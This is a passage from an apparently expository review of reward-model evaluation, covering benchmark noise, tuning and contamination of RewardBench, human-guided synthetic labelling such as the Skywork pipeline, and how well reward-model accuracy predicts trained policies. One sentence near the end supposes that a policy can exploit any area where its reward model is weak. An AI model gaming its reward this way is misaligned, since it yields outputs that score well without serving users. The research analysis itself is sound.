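Some benchmark designers avoid the problem by leaving preferences out. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 around correctness because human and model preferences are subjective, and a benchmark made from them encourages developers to optimise for one group's taste. They wanted to measure skills that matter in practice, such as spotting factual errors and following precise instructions. In the safety section, they tried to avoid requests where users might disagree about what a model should do.

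They also included 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.8 and "brown" 1.0, the model meets both criteria. If "green" scores 1.2 instead, the model still ranks the answers correctly, but it would teach the policy to say "red" nearly every time.

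This makes the labels far more reliable, but such a test can't show whether a reward model matches people's preferences on questions of taste. If *Beyond the Binary* is right about how common these questions are, the test leaves out much of what people ask chatbots.

### Why noise doesn't explain the rankings

Noise lowers every model's score, but it doesn't explain why models that lead on constructed tests do no better on human votes. If the ceiling is 80%, meaning that single votes match the majority view 80% of the time, a reward model that matches the majority on a share m of pairs should match 0.2 + 0.6m of single votes. A 10-point lead in matching the majority would therefore shrink to six points on single votes, but it wouldn't disappear.

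The older reward models don't follow this pattern. Those that scored above 90% on RewardBench led the rest by 8.4 points on that benchmark. If noise limits accuracy on the PPE votes to 80%, their lead there should have shrunk to about five points, but they were 0.2 points behind. PPE has enough votes to detect a five-point difference easily.

Wang and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four human-labelled datasets and tested each version on RewardBench and on the older test sets, most of which have human labels:

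| Training data | RewardBench | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 67.7 |

The older sets include test pairs from Anthropic's data, which gives the HH-RLHF version an advantage. The HelpSteer version did not have this advantage, yet it beat the HelpSteer2 version by 1.2 points on the older sets after trailing it by 22.7 on RewardBench. If the ceiling on the older sets were 75%, noise would have halved the HelpSteer2 version's lead, leaving it about 11 points ahead.

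Noise could change which of two models scores higher if some pairs are noisier than others, because a model that does well where voters agree would beat one that does well where they are split. For this to explain the PPE results, the RewardBench leaders would have to be weaker on the pairs where voters mostly agree. That seems unlikely, since those pairs are probably the most similar to RewardBench's own. The lost lead must come from a systematic difference between the tests, such as voters' taste for longer answers, faults that are easier to spot in constructed pairs, or training aimed at RewardBench.

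## Fourth explanation: reward models are tuned to a familiar benchmark

A team that tests every version of its reward model on RewardBench and keeps the best one will end up with a model suited to RewardBench, even if the model never trains on the benchmark's pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting. Adaptive overfitting can happen with human labels as easily as with synthetic ones.

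### How selection raises a score

Choosing the highest-scoring model inflates its score through luck, but only slightly. At 93% accuracy, the sampling error on an overall RewardBench score is about half a point. The leaderboard listed 166 reward models in 2025. If all of them were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the top one would score about 1.4 points too high. The older models above 90% lead the rest by 8.4 points, so their developers must have made them better at judging RewardBench's pairs.

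In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe some of the choices behind such a model. They tried eight loss functions, which scored between 87.6% and 93.8% on RewardBench, and kept the best, the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Later they filtered their training data further and reached 96.8%. They held that version back for more testing, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected overfitting.

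Their training data also resembles the benchmark. Of the 81,973 pairs, 6,709 follow the same rule on refusals as RewardBench's Safety category. Another 8,504 come from a dataset of well-written answers with specific errors, much like parts of Chat Hard. ArmoRM, a reward model that was near the top of RewardBench, labeled 59,539 pairs. This data teaches a reward model reasonable things, and the team may not have chosen it with the benchmark in mind, but it prepares a model better for RewardBench than for Arena votes.

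### A leaderboard of close relatives

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. They concluded that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. Several developers had taken the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and changed the loss function, but none of these variants matched Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 on average across the benchmarks. Two of them, LDL-Reward and QRM-Gemma, beat it on RewardBench by 0.7 and 0.1 points but scored 1.2 and 11.3 points lower on the PPE votes.

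The top 20 therefore provide far fewer than 20 independent tests of whether a high RewardBench score correlates with agreement with human judgments. One widely copied dataset that contains little information about Arena voters' preferences could produce much of the pattern.

The paper's scores do show on which benchmarks the leaders keep their advantage. The table splits the same 24 older reward models into those that scored above 90% on RewardBench and the rest, and gives each group's average. JudgeBench uses hard questions with checkable answers, and RMB uses GPT-4's ratings, which people then verified.

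| Test | Above 90% on RewardBench (14 models) | Other models (10) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 84.7 | 8.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.7 | 55.9 | 15.8 |
| RM-Bench | 70.4 | 68.4 | 2.0 |
| JudgeBench | 63.7 | 61.7 | 2.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.1 | 59.3 | 1.8 |
| RMB | 65.8 | 65.2 | 0.6 |
| PPE human votes | 60.9 | 61.1 | −0.2 |

The leading models' advantage nearly disappears on most of the tests, including those with checkable answers, where disagreement among voters is not a factor. Tuning to RewardBench would produce this pattern. But the same models are far ahead on RewardBench 2, which was released after all of them and mostly uses previously unpublished prompts. They can't have memorised it, so what they learned must apply to more than RewardBench's own pairs.

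### Benchmark prompts in the training data

The best-documented contamination of RewardBench involves the Skywork dataset. About a third of its pairs came from Magpie Ultra, which was made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and having it write both the user's requests and the answers. Some of those requests were already in RewardBench, including one that began by proposing a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Lambert, who listed the matches in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts. Some of RewardBench's prompts had come from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

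Skywork, the company behind the dataset, removed 4,957 pairs and released the remaining 77,016 as version 0.2. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also checked other datasets for prompts that shared a run of at least seven words or so with RewardBench:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
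| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Preference 700K, which several well-known reward models used, matches more than a quarter of RewardBench's prompts.

Yet removing the pairs did not lower scores. After retraining on version 0.2, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5% to 93.1%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. By Lambert's count, 530 of the 673 matched prompts were in the Reasoning category, but both models improved there too, by 0.5 and 2.0 points. The team used a validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, which may have raised scores a little. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

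This is probably because only the prompts had leaked. Llama wrote new answers and ArmoRM labelled them, so the pairs didn't reveal which of RewardBench's answers was the chosen one. Leaked answers inflate scores much more. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a chat model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks when its training data included three complete copies of each, compared with 42.5% when it was trained on a similar amount of clean data.

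Leaked benchmark data can also come from the language model that developers start with. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some public base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. To limit this risk, Wang and colleagues, who compared models' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, chose benchmarks released no more than a month before their base model.

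### A second RewardBench

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and less exposed. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests that people had typed to chatbots. The benchmark has six sections:

- Factuality (475 prompts) asks for the answer without false statements.
- Precise instruction following (160) adds a rule such as avoiding the letter "u".
- Math (183) ranges from middle-school geometry to college calculus.
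- Safety (450) tests when a model should refuse.
- Focus (495) sets a relevant answer against answers to slightly different questions.
- Ties (102) has questions with several right answers.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Much of that drop may come from the format, since a model must pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that is right on 93% of pairs would be right on only about 80% of sets of four if its mistakes were independent.

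Malik and colleagues found better evidence of tuning in the correlation between scores on the two benchmarks. They had trained 120 reward models without selecting them for RewardBench. If both benchmarks measure general skill, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. Tuning to RewardBench, the older benchmark, would inflate scores on it by different amounts for different models and so weaken the correlation. The correlation was weaker for outside models than for the team's own, which they interpret as a possible sign of "metric capture".

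The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team deliberately trained some bad models on flipped labels, and a wide range of quality raises any correlation. The correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.97 for 17 of the team's models, but it falls to 0.90 without the three weakest, one of which scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2. The scores in the Skywork paper give a correlation of 0.87 for the 24 older outside models, so there is very little difference for tuning to explain.

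Like the original, RewardBench 2 has many constructed wrong answers, which may be why the leaders still do well on it. Every wrong answer in Focus comes from a model given an altered prompt, and more than half of the Factuality questions use errors that the team asked for. Some of the unsafe answers come from jailbroken models. Only Math and precise instruction following, 343 prompts in all, rely entirely on natural mistakes. INF-ORM scores 96.4% on Safety and 90.3% on Focus, but 69.9% on Math and 41.9% on precise instructions. Those last two sections may simply be harder, but when the team compared both kinds of error in Factuality, natural ones were the hardest for reward models to catch. The team kept the requested errors to have enough questions.

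The team's own models show how a choice of training data can favour this kind of test. Starting from the same Tülu model and using the same settings, they trained one reward model on the Tülu preference mix and another on Skywork's:

| RewardBench 2 section | Tülu mix | Skywork mix |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 71.3 | 93.7 |
| Safety | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Precise instructions | 35.6 | 37.5 |
| Ties | 56.1 | 57.5 |
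| Math | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Factuality | 74.3 | 62.9 |

Skywork's data helps most with off-topic answers and refusals, which RewardBench also tests, but makes the model much worse at spotting false statements. After the switch to this data, these models scored an average of 27 points lower on the PPE votes than on RewardBench, up from 16 before. A developer can tune a model to a benchmark this way without seeing the test questions, simply by choosing the dataset that scores better.

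### Models that nobody selected on RewardBench

If tuning causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for models that nobody chose for their RewardBench scores, such as general-purpose chatbots used as judges. GPT-4o drops 19.0 points from RewardBench to the PPE votes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops 16.9, from 84.2% to 67.3%. The ten lower-scoring reward models drop 23.6 points on average, and the 14 leaders drop 32.2.

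So the prediction holds, although a judge also benefits from reading both answers together. J1-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained specifically to judge, does too, yet it still drops 27 points. It beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points on RewardBench but trails it by 1.4 points on the votes.

Noise in the votes could explain most of the judges' remaining drop. If 80% of votes match the majority view, a judge that matched that view as often as GPT-4o matches RewardBench's labels would agree with 72% of votes. GPT-4o agrees with about 68%.

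Malik and colleagues' Tülu-trained reward models are a closer comparison because, like the leaderboard models, they score each answer separately. Their 16-point drop is small, but they match hardly more votes than the leaderboard models do. Avoiding RewardBench narrowed the gap by lowering their RewardBench scores. Tuning can therefore explain why many reward models score 93% or 95% on RewardBench instead of 80% or 85%, but not why they predict so few votes.

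### Doubts about the newest scores

Tuning may since have spread to other benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2 leads on all seven that its developers used, including the PPE votes, which have been public since 2024. Zhilin Wang (2025) found this suspicious and tested it in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed that instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which answer is right. Four Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had the highest scores of all, lost 13.6 and ended up below the main version.

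On 154 questions, 13.6 points is 21 questions, so the result is only suggestive. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had removed any training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. A stricter check that also covered the answers and looked for matches as short as five words found no real contamination. Wang points out that such searches miss paraphrased questions, and that the team had not released the data, so nobody else could check. If PPE votes did leak, the 80% estimate of the agreement ceiling would lose its support.

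*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting new votes. It had 87 people compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, but only one drew on stored notes about the user. On the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, Skywork-Reward-V2 models picked the preferred answer 58.8% of the time on average, and a prompted judge model 59.6%. People who repeated the task three days later stuck to their strong preferences 73.9% of the time, so noise isn't the main reason for the low scores. The reward models' high PPE scores did not carry over to these votes, but tuning to the benchmark may not be why, since the judge did no better and the task is unusual. The reward models and the judge both chose the personalised answer much more often than the users did.

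## Can model-made labels match human raters when people guide them?

The four explanations imply different results from better labels. If judge models' preferences cause the gap, labels made with human guidance should raise agreement with human votes. The problem would then be how developers make synthetic data, not that it is synthetic. If noise in the votes causes the gap, better labels should help very little. The largest open attempt to combine human and model labelling was made for Skywork-Reward-V2.

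### How the Skywork pipeline uses people

Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs. In over 99% of them, language models had written the prompt, the answers or both. The first stage used fewer than a million pairs, drawn from a pool that included all those that people had originally labelled. For each pair, language models wrote a short description covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user wanted, and how to judge the answers. The team then repeated four steps eight times:

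1. Annotators label some of the pairs, following the description and correcting it where necessary. They have to look up factual claims in a search engine and get a language model to run any code. They can consult chatbots, but the final decision is theirs. Their verdicts are the gold labels.
2. The team trains a reward model on model-made labels, called silver labels, and tests it on the gold ones.
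3. For each gold pair, the pipeline retrieves similar pairs that nobody has checked, and retrieves more of them where the reward model did badly.
4. Several judge models label the retrieved pairs. Their prompts include up to eight similar pairs with gold labels. Each judge votes several times, and the combined verdicts become new silver labels.

The number of pairs to retrieve, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people chose:

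k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The rule therefore adds eight similar pairs for each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong. It adds four for a pair that the model gets right with a probability of 0.6, and one for a pair at 0.95. The factor 1 − p also determines how strongly a pair affects a reward model under the Bradley–Terry loss, so the rule adds the most pairs where training has the most left to correct.

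The second stage covers the remaining pairs without any new human labels. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on gold labels check each pair's original label. If the first-stage model disagrees with the label, judge models check it too, again with gold examples in their prompts. The pipeline keeps a pair if the gold-trained model and either the first-stage model or the judges agree with the original label. This left 26 million pairs. The experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2 also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

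Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than 0.5% of the final dataset.

These gold labels differ from Arena votes. The annotators followed written guidelines, prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded any they couldn't decide on. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss minority preferences.

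### How much agreement improved

The version built on Qwen3-8B matches 70.6% of the PPE votes. GPT-4o as a judge matches 67.7%, and INF-ORM, one of the two best older reward models on this test, matches 64.2%. But the Qwen3 version scores 93.7% on RewardBench, 23 points higher than on PPE. INF-ORM's gap is 31 points, so the new data closed about a quarter of it.

The choice of base model matters even more. Among reward models trained on the same curated data, the one built on Qwen2.5-7B matches 66.4% of the votes, compared with 76.9% for Gemma 2 9B and 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing reward models that share a base is therefore fairer. Gemma 2 2B reaches 67.9% with the curated data, while another team's reward model built on the same base reaches at most 59.7%. The two teams also used different training methods, but most of the eight-point gap probably comes from the data.

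### Taking the people out

To find out what the human labels contributed, Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran the first stage without them. Judge models and the current best reward model filtered the same pairs, with no gold examples in the prompts. The table gives average benchmark scores after eight rounds:

| Method | Kept pairs only | With reversed pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.2 | – |
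| Judges and reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added almost five points on the kept pairs. Reversing the discarded labels added another four points with guidance but almost nothing without it, which suggests that unguided models were poor at identifying wrong labels.

In a separate test on the first round alone, filtering by unguided judges raised the average by 0.1 points, while human filtering put it 2.3 points above the starting model. Showing the judges similar gold pairs raised the average by 0.9 points over unguided judging. All these figures are averages over several benchmarks, most of which use constructed pairs or checkable answers. They are good evidence that guidance improves the data, but don't show how much of the improvement on human votes comes from guidance.

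People also needed help from models. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points, which is within the differences between the subsets they labelled. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the model-written descriptions, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and chatbots as well. Checking facts and code probably improves a reward model's ability to recognize correct answers more than its ability to predict what voters like.

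The team also relabelled the gold pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original gold labels, in percent:

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without AI tools | 81 | 76 |
| Judge models with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| The same, with similar gold pairs retrieved | 93 | 84 |

By the agreement formula, a reward model that copied 95% of the unguided labels on subjective pairs would match the gold labels 62% of the time, about what older reward models score on the PPE votes. If it copied the fully guided labels equally well, it would match the gold labels 81% of the time. However, the comparison favours guided judges, because their examples come from the same annotators who made the gold labels. It shows that judges can learn one group's standards from examples, but this may not carry over to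 Arena's voters, who are a different group.

Human labels also improved the filter in the second stage. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71% and 60%. The reward model trained only on gold labels reached 84% and 88% by itself, so it accounted for most of the improvement.

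But some of the apparent gain from human guidance may come from newer judge models. A panel of all the pipeline's judges, voting directly on the PPE pairs without guidance, matched 75.7% of human votes, while the panel that Frick and colleagues assembled in 2024 matched 68.6%. The newer panel's score also suggests that the ceiling on agreement is at least 75%, and this estimate doesn't rely on Skywork's disputed training data.

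### Learning from the voters themselves

A simpler way to predict Arena votes is to train on Arena votes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on each of dozens of public datasets. The table shows six of them:

| Training data | Source of the labels | RewardBench | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 100,000 votes | Site visitors | 74.5 | 69.4 |
| Arena, 55,000 votes | Site visitors | 75.0 | 67.1 |
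| HelpSteer3 | Annotators | 87.2 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B mix | Language model | 82.1 | 63.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators | 83.7 | 61.5 |

The reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes drops only five points between the two tests, mostly because it does badly on RewardBench. It comes within about a point of the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with a tiny fraction of the data. The pipeline's first stage used public human-labelled data, which probably included these votes, so some of the Qwen3 version's 70.6% may come from the votes rather than from guided model labels.

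The two datasets labelled by annotators do no better on the votes, on average, than the two labelled by language models. It seems to matter more whose judgments the labels record than whether a person or a model made the labels. But the datasets differ in size, prompts and answers, so the labels may not be the only cause.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, removed most of those differences by having Gemini 3 Flash label the pairs behind 155,577 Arena votes. They then trained small reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 of Gemini's labels for other pairs in the set, and on both together. The human votes gave the lowest loss on held-out test pairs, the model labels gave the highest, and the mixture came in between. Because the prompts and answers came from the same source, the result shows that the model's labels were worse,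 even though there were more than twice as many.

That changed when the team gave some training pairs more weight than others. They trained a reward model, measured its loss on a small trusted set, and calculated how that loss would change if each training pair had slightly more weight. They then adjusted the weights and repeated the process. A pair that made the reward model fit the trusted set worse could end up with no weight. With these weights, Gemini's labels alone did nearly as well as the human votes, and the mixture did better than either. This is also a form of human guidance, since a few thousand trusted pairs determine which of the model-made labels count.

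The weights also undid most of the harm from adding votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, so human votes can benefit from the same treatment as model labels. The experiment used a reward model with only half a billion parameters and measured loss instead of accuracy, so it can't show how many more votes a reward model trained on a weighted mixture would predict correctly.

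### Sending only some pairs to people

Developers can also save money by asking people to check only the labels most likely to be wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on the result. They then ranked the training pairs by how far the reward model scored the answer labelled as better above the other one. Labels were usually right at the top of this ranking and usually wrong at the bottom, where the other answer scored much higher, so the method reversed the bottom labels automatically. People checked the uncertain pairs ranked just above the reversed ones. The researchers then retrained the reward model on the corrected data and repeated the process.

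Human-guided model labeling produced labels about as accurate as full human annotation on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and a set of Reddit summaries, with 6 to 7% of the human work. Accuracy here means agreement with the human labels that came with those datasets.

The method depends on mistakes standing out from the rest of the data. If a judge consistently prefers long answers, the resulting mistakes don't stand out, because the reward model learns the same preference and confidently agrees with the wrong labels. People therefore never see them. Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by having people check a small sample (under 0.1% of the data) of the pairs where the reward model is most confident. This check would expose a judge that had badly misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a mild bias.

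Judge models can remove some errors without human help. *PADMÉ* (2026) used them to filter synthetic pairs, and the labels' agreement with the majority verdict of three annotators rose from 73.3% to 84.6%. The annotators' confidence in their verdicts, a rough measure of how easy the pairs were, rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is some evidence that the filter removed bad labels and didn't just keep the easy pairs.

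### Training judges on human verdicts and reasons

Developers can also train the judge instead of correcting its labels. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reason about each pair of responses before choosing one. They then used DPO to make reasoning that led to the labelled verdict more likely than reasoning that led to the other one. Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 67.8% to 73.9%, about the same as an ordinary reward model. The trained judge scored 81.9% on RewardBench. Training only on reasoning that led to the labelled verdict brought no improvement.

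The paper describes the method as producing labels that match human judgments, but UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model. The experiment therefore showed that a judge can learn to imitate another model's preferences, but not whether it can learn people's.

Wang and colleagues found that generative reward models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and they used human critiques to address this. Their method, RM-NLHF, gives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one. It adds a bonus if the model's critique makes similar main points to the annotator's, as measured by another language model. Few datasets include human critiques, so the method also trains a separate model to predict the bonus where critiques are missing, and keeps updating it as the reward model trains. Without these predictions, giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked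 worse than giving no bonus.

With everything else unchanged, the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 71.3% to 73.8% and its scores on six other benchmarks by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The critiques also became more specific, with more words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" and less vague praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

These gains are small. The 32-billion-parameter version reaches 83.2% on HelpSteer3, the same as OpenAI's o3, which had no special training, and o3 does better on four of the other six benchmarks. The trained model also had an advantage on HelpSteer3 because that dataset supplied the human critiques. As with the Skywork pipeline, the training taught a model the standards of one group of annotators, which carried over only partly to other tests.

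### What a fixed budget buys

Human labels cost far more than model labels, so Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the two at equal budgets rather than equal numbers of labels. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, based on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers for an earlier dataset. A synthetic pair cost about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summarization, nearly all of it for the judge. A budget of $1,000 therefore buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

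The team trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first on the chosen answers and then with DPO. Another language model compared their answers with reference answers. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did as well as or better than human data. On helpfulness, HelpSteer3's human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never matched the best synthetic result.

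However, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 budget. At $13,000, mixing the two kinds of data did not beat using the better kind alone. Driss and colleagues found the same for an unweighted mixture, and theirs did better only after they weighted the pairs.

The labelling judge voted 32 times on each helpfulness pair, and on average 91.9% of its votes matched its own majority verdict. This measures how consistent the judge is, not how often it agrees with people, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% whether or not people agreed with it.

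A different model judged the final results, and two of the paper's authors checked its verdicts on 50 helpfulness comparisons. Its verdicts matched one author's 72% of the time and the other's 76%, while the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. With so few comparisons, each figure has a sampling error of about six points, so the judge could be as reliable as a person or clearly worse. On summarization, the two authors agreed only 60% of the time.

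Language models produced both the labels and the final scores, so preferences shared by the two models could have favoured synthetic data. The evaluation judge agreed with a second judge on 84% of helpfulness comparisons, more often than it agreed with either of the two authors. But its kappa with the second judge was only 0.44, about the same as its kappas of 0.43 and 0.50 with the authors, so there is little sign that the judges agree especially well with each other. A shared preference for long answers can't explain the result either, because models trained on synthetic data wrote much shorter answers than those trained on HelpSteer3.

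A bigger limitation is that Banerjee and colleagues trained policies, not reward models. Their policies learned from the chosen answers as well as the labels, and a few hundred human examples may be too few to teach a model to write good replies. The study therefore can't show which labels would produce a reward model that agrees with people more often.

The result also depends on the price of human labels. The team found that varying it from $1.00 to $1.60 a pair made little difference. But at the $0.10 to $0.70 a pair paid for Skywork's annotations, the 10,000 human pairs in the largest test would have cost $1,000 to $7,000 instead of $13,000.

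Price may also explain why this study favours synthetic data while the experiment with Gemini's labels favours human votes. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness data, 45,000 human labels would cost $58,500 and 110,000 model labels about $1,100. A human vote can improve a reward model more than a model's label does and still be worse value for money, unless people vote for free, as they do on Arena.

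## Does agreement with human raters predict better-trained models?

For developers who train policies with reward models, agreement with human votes matters only if reward models with higher agreement also produce policies that people prefer. Testing this is expensive because it requires training and evaluating a separate policy for each reward model. Several studies since 2024 have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured policy quality differently.

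### Nine reward models, judged by voters

Frick and colleagues had members of the public judge the trained policies. They picked nine popular general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each one to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The procedure was the same for all nine:

1. The team collected 8,000 prompts. Arena users had written 7,000 of them, and the rest came from a general-knowledge test and a maths test.
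2. Llama wrote 16 answers to each prompt, with varying amounts of randomness, for a total of 128,000 answers.
3. The reward model scored all 16 answers. The top-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model.
4. The team trained Llama on the resulting 8,000 pairs with DPO.

They then put the nine policies on Arena alongside the original Llama model and some other Llama models. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 blind votes.

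| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE votes (%) | Arena score of its policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (original Llama) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
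| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The differences are modest. The best policy leads the original Llama by 38 points, so it would win about 55% of contests between them.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores better than any other type of measure the team tried, with a reported correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. Nemotron and the two Skywork models scored between 92.0% and 93.8% on RewardBench, but voters liked the policies trained with them no better than the original Llama.

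Some reward models are clear exceptions. OffsetBias matched 59.1% of votes, slightly fewer than the rule that always picks the longer answer, yet its policy beat the original Llama by 22 points. InternLM2-20B matched 61.0%, but its policy scored five points below the original. The two policies' intervals don't overlap, so chance in the Arena votes is unlikely to explain the gap. Performance on PPE's questions with checkable answers doesn't explain it either, since the two reward models scored about the same (64% and 63%).

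The correlation also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracy and produced the best policies. Calculated from the scores in the table, it is 0.71 for all nine reward models and 0.28 without those two. With only nine models, even a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared dozens of combinations of metrics and prompt categories, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance.

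A reward model's ability to rank the 20 chatbots in PPE had almost no correlation with the score of the policy it trained. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots almost perfectly but trained one of the worst policies. This makes sense because all 16 answers to a training prompt come from the same model, so knowing which chatbots are better doesn't help to choose between them. The correlation between agreement with human raters and policy score rose to 0.80 when the team focused on each reward model's weakest prompt categories instead of its average. The team suggests that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

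DPO gives a policy little opportunity to do that, because the policy learns from a fixed set of answers that the original model wrote. Under PPO, the policy keeps writing new answers as it trains. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might favour different reward models, and that their results apply to one base model.

### Picking answers and training on them

Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 predicts results in both best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, they had a Tülu model write 16 answers to each question from seven tests, covering areas including maths, code, factual knowledge and following instructions. They had 113 reward models each pick the best answers. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. The Factuality section predicted the results best overall, and the Math section predicted results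 in maths and code especially well. The 113 models ranged widely in quality, which raises the correlation, but they still provide much better evidence than nine models can.

PPO gave a different result. The team trained the same Tülu model separately with each of 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, so the benchmark was of some use. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 trained policies about as good as the DPO version, so a higher score within that range made almost no difference.

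Some reward models did far worse in PPO training than you would expect from their benchmark scores. When the team trained the Tülu policy with reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, results dropped sharply, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same Llama base model, so differences in their later training were enough to cause the drop. Results also fell when a reward model had been trained only on Skywork's data and the PPO prompts came from the Tülu mix. Other benchmarks had the same trouble predicting PPO results.

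Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for good PPO training but doesn't guarantee it. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

Lineage may have affected the Arena experiment too. Four of the five reward models built on Llama produced policies that scored higher than the original Llama, compared with one of the four built on other models. Lineage would account for the results of both OffsetBias, which is based on Llama, and InternLM2-20B, which isn't. Nine models are too few to separate the effect of lineage from that of accuracy.

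### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models with nearly identical benchmark scores. Qwen3-14B matches 65.2% of the PPE votes and RRM-32B 65.1%, and their scores on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2 differ by only 0.6 points. They used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

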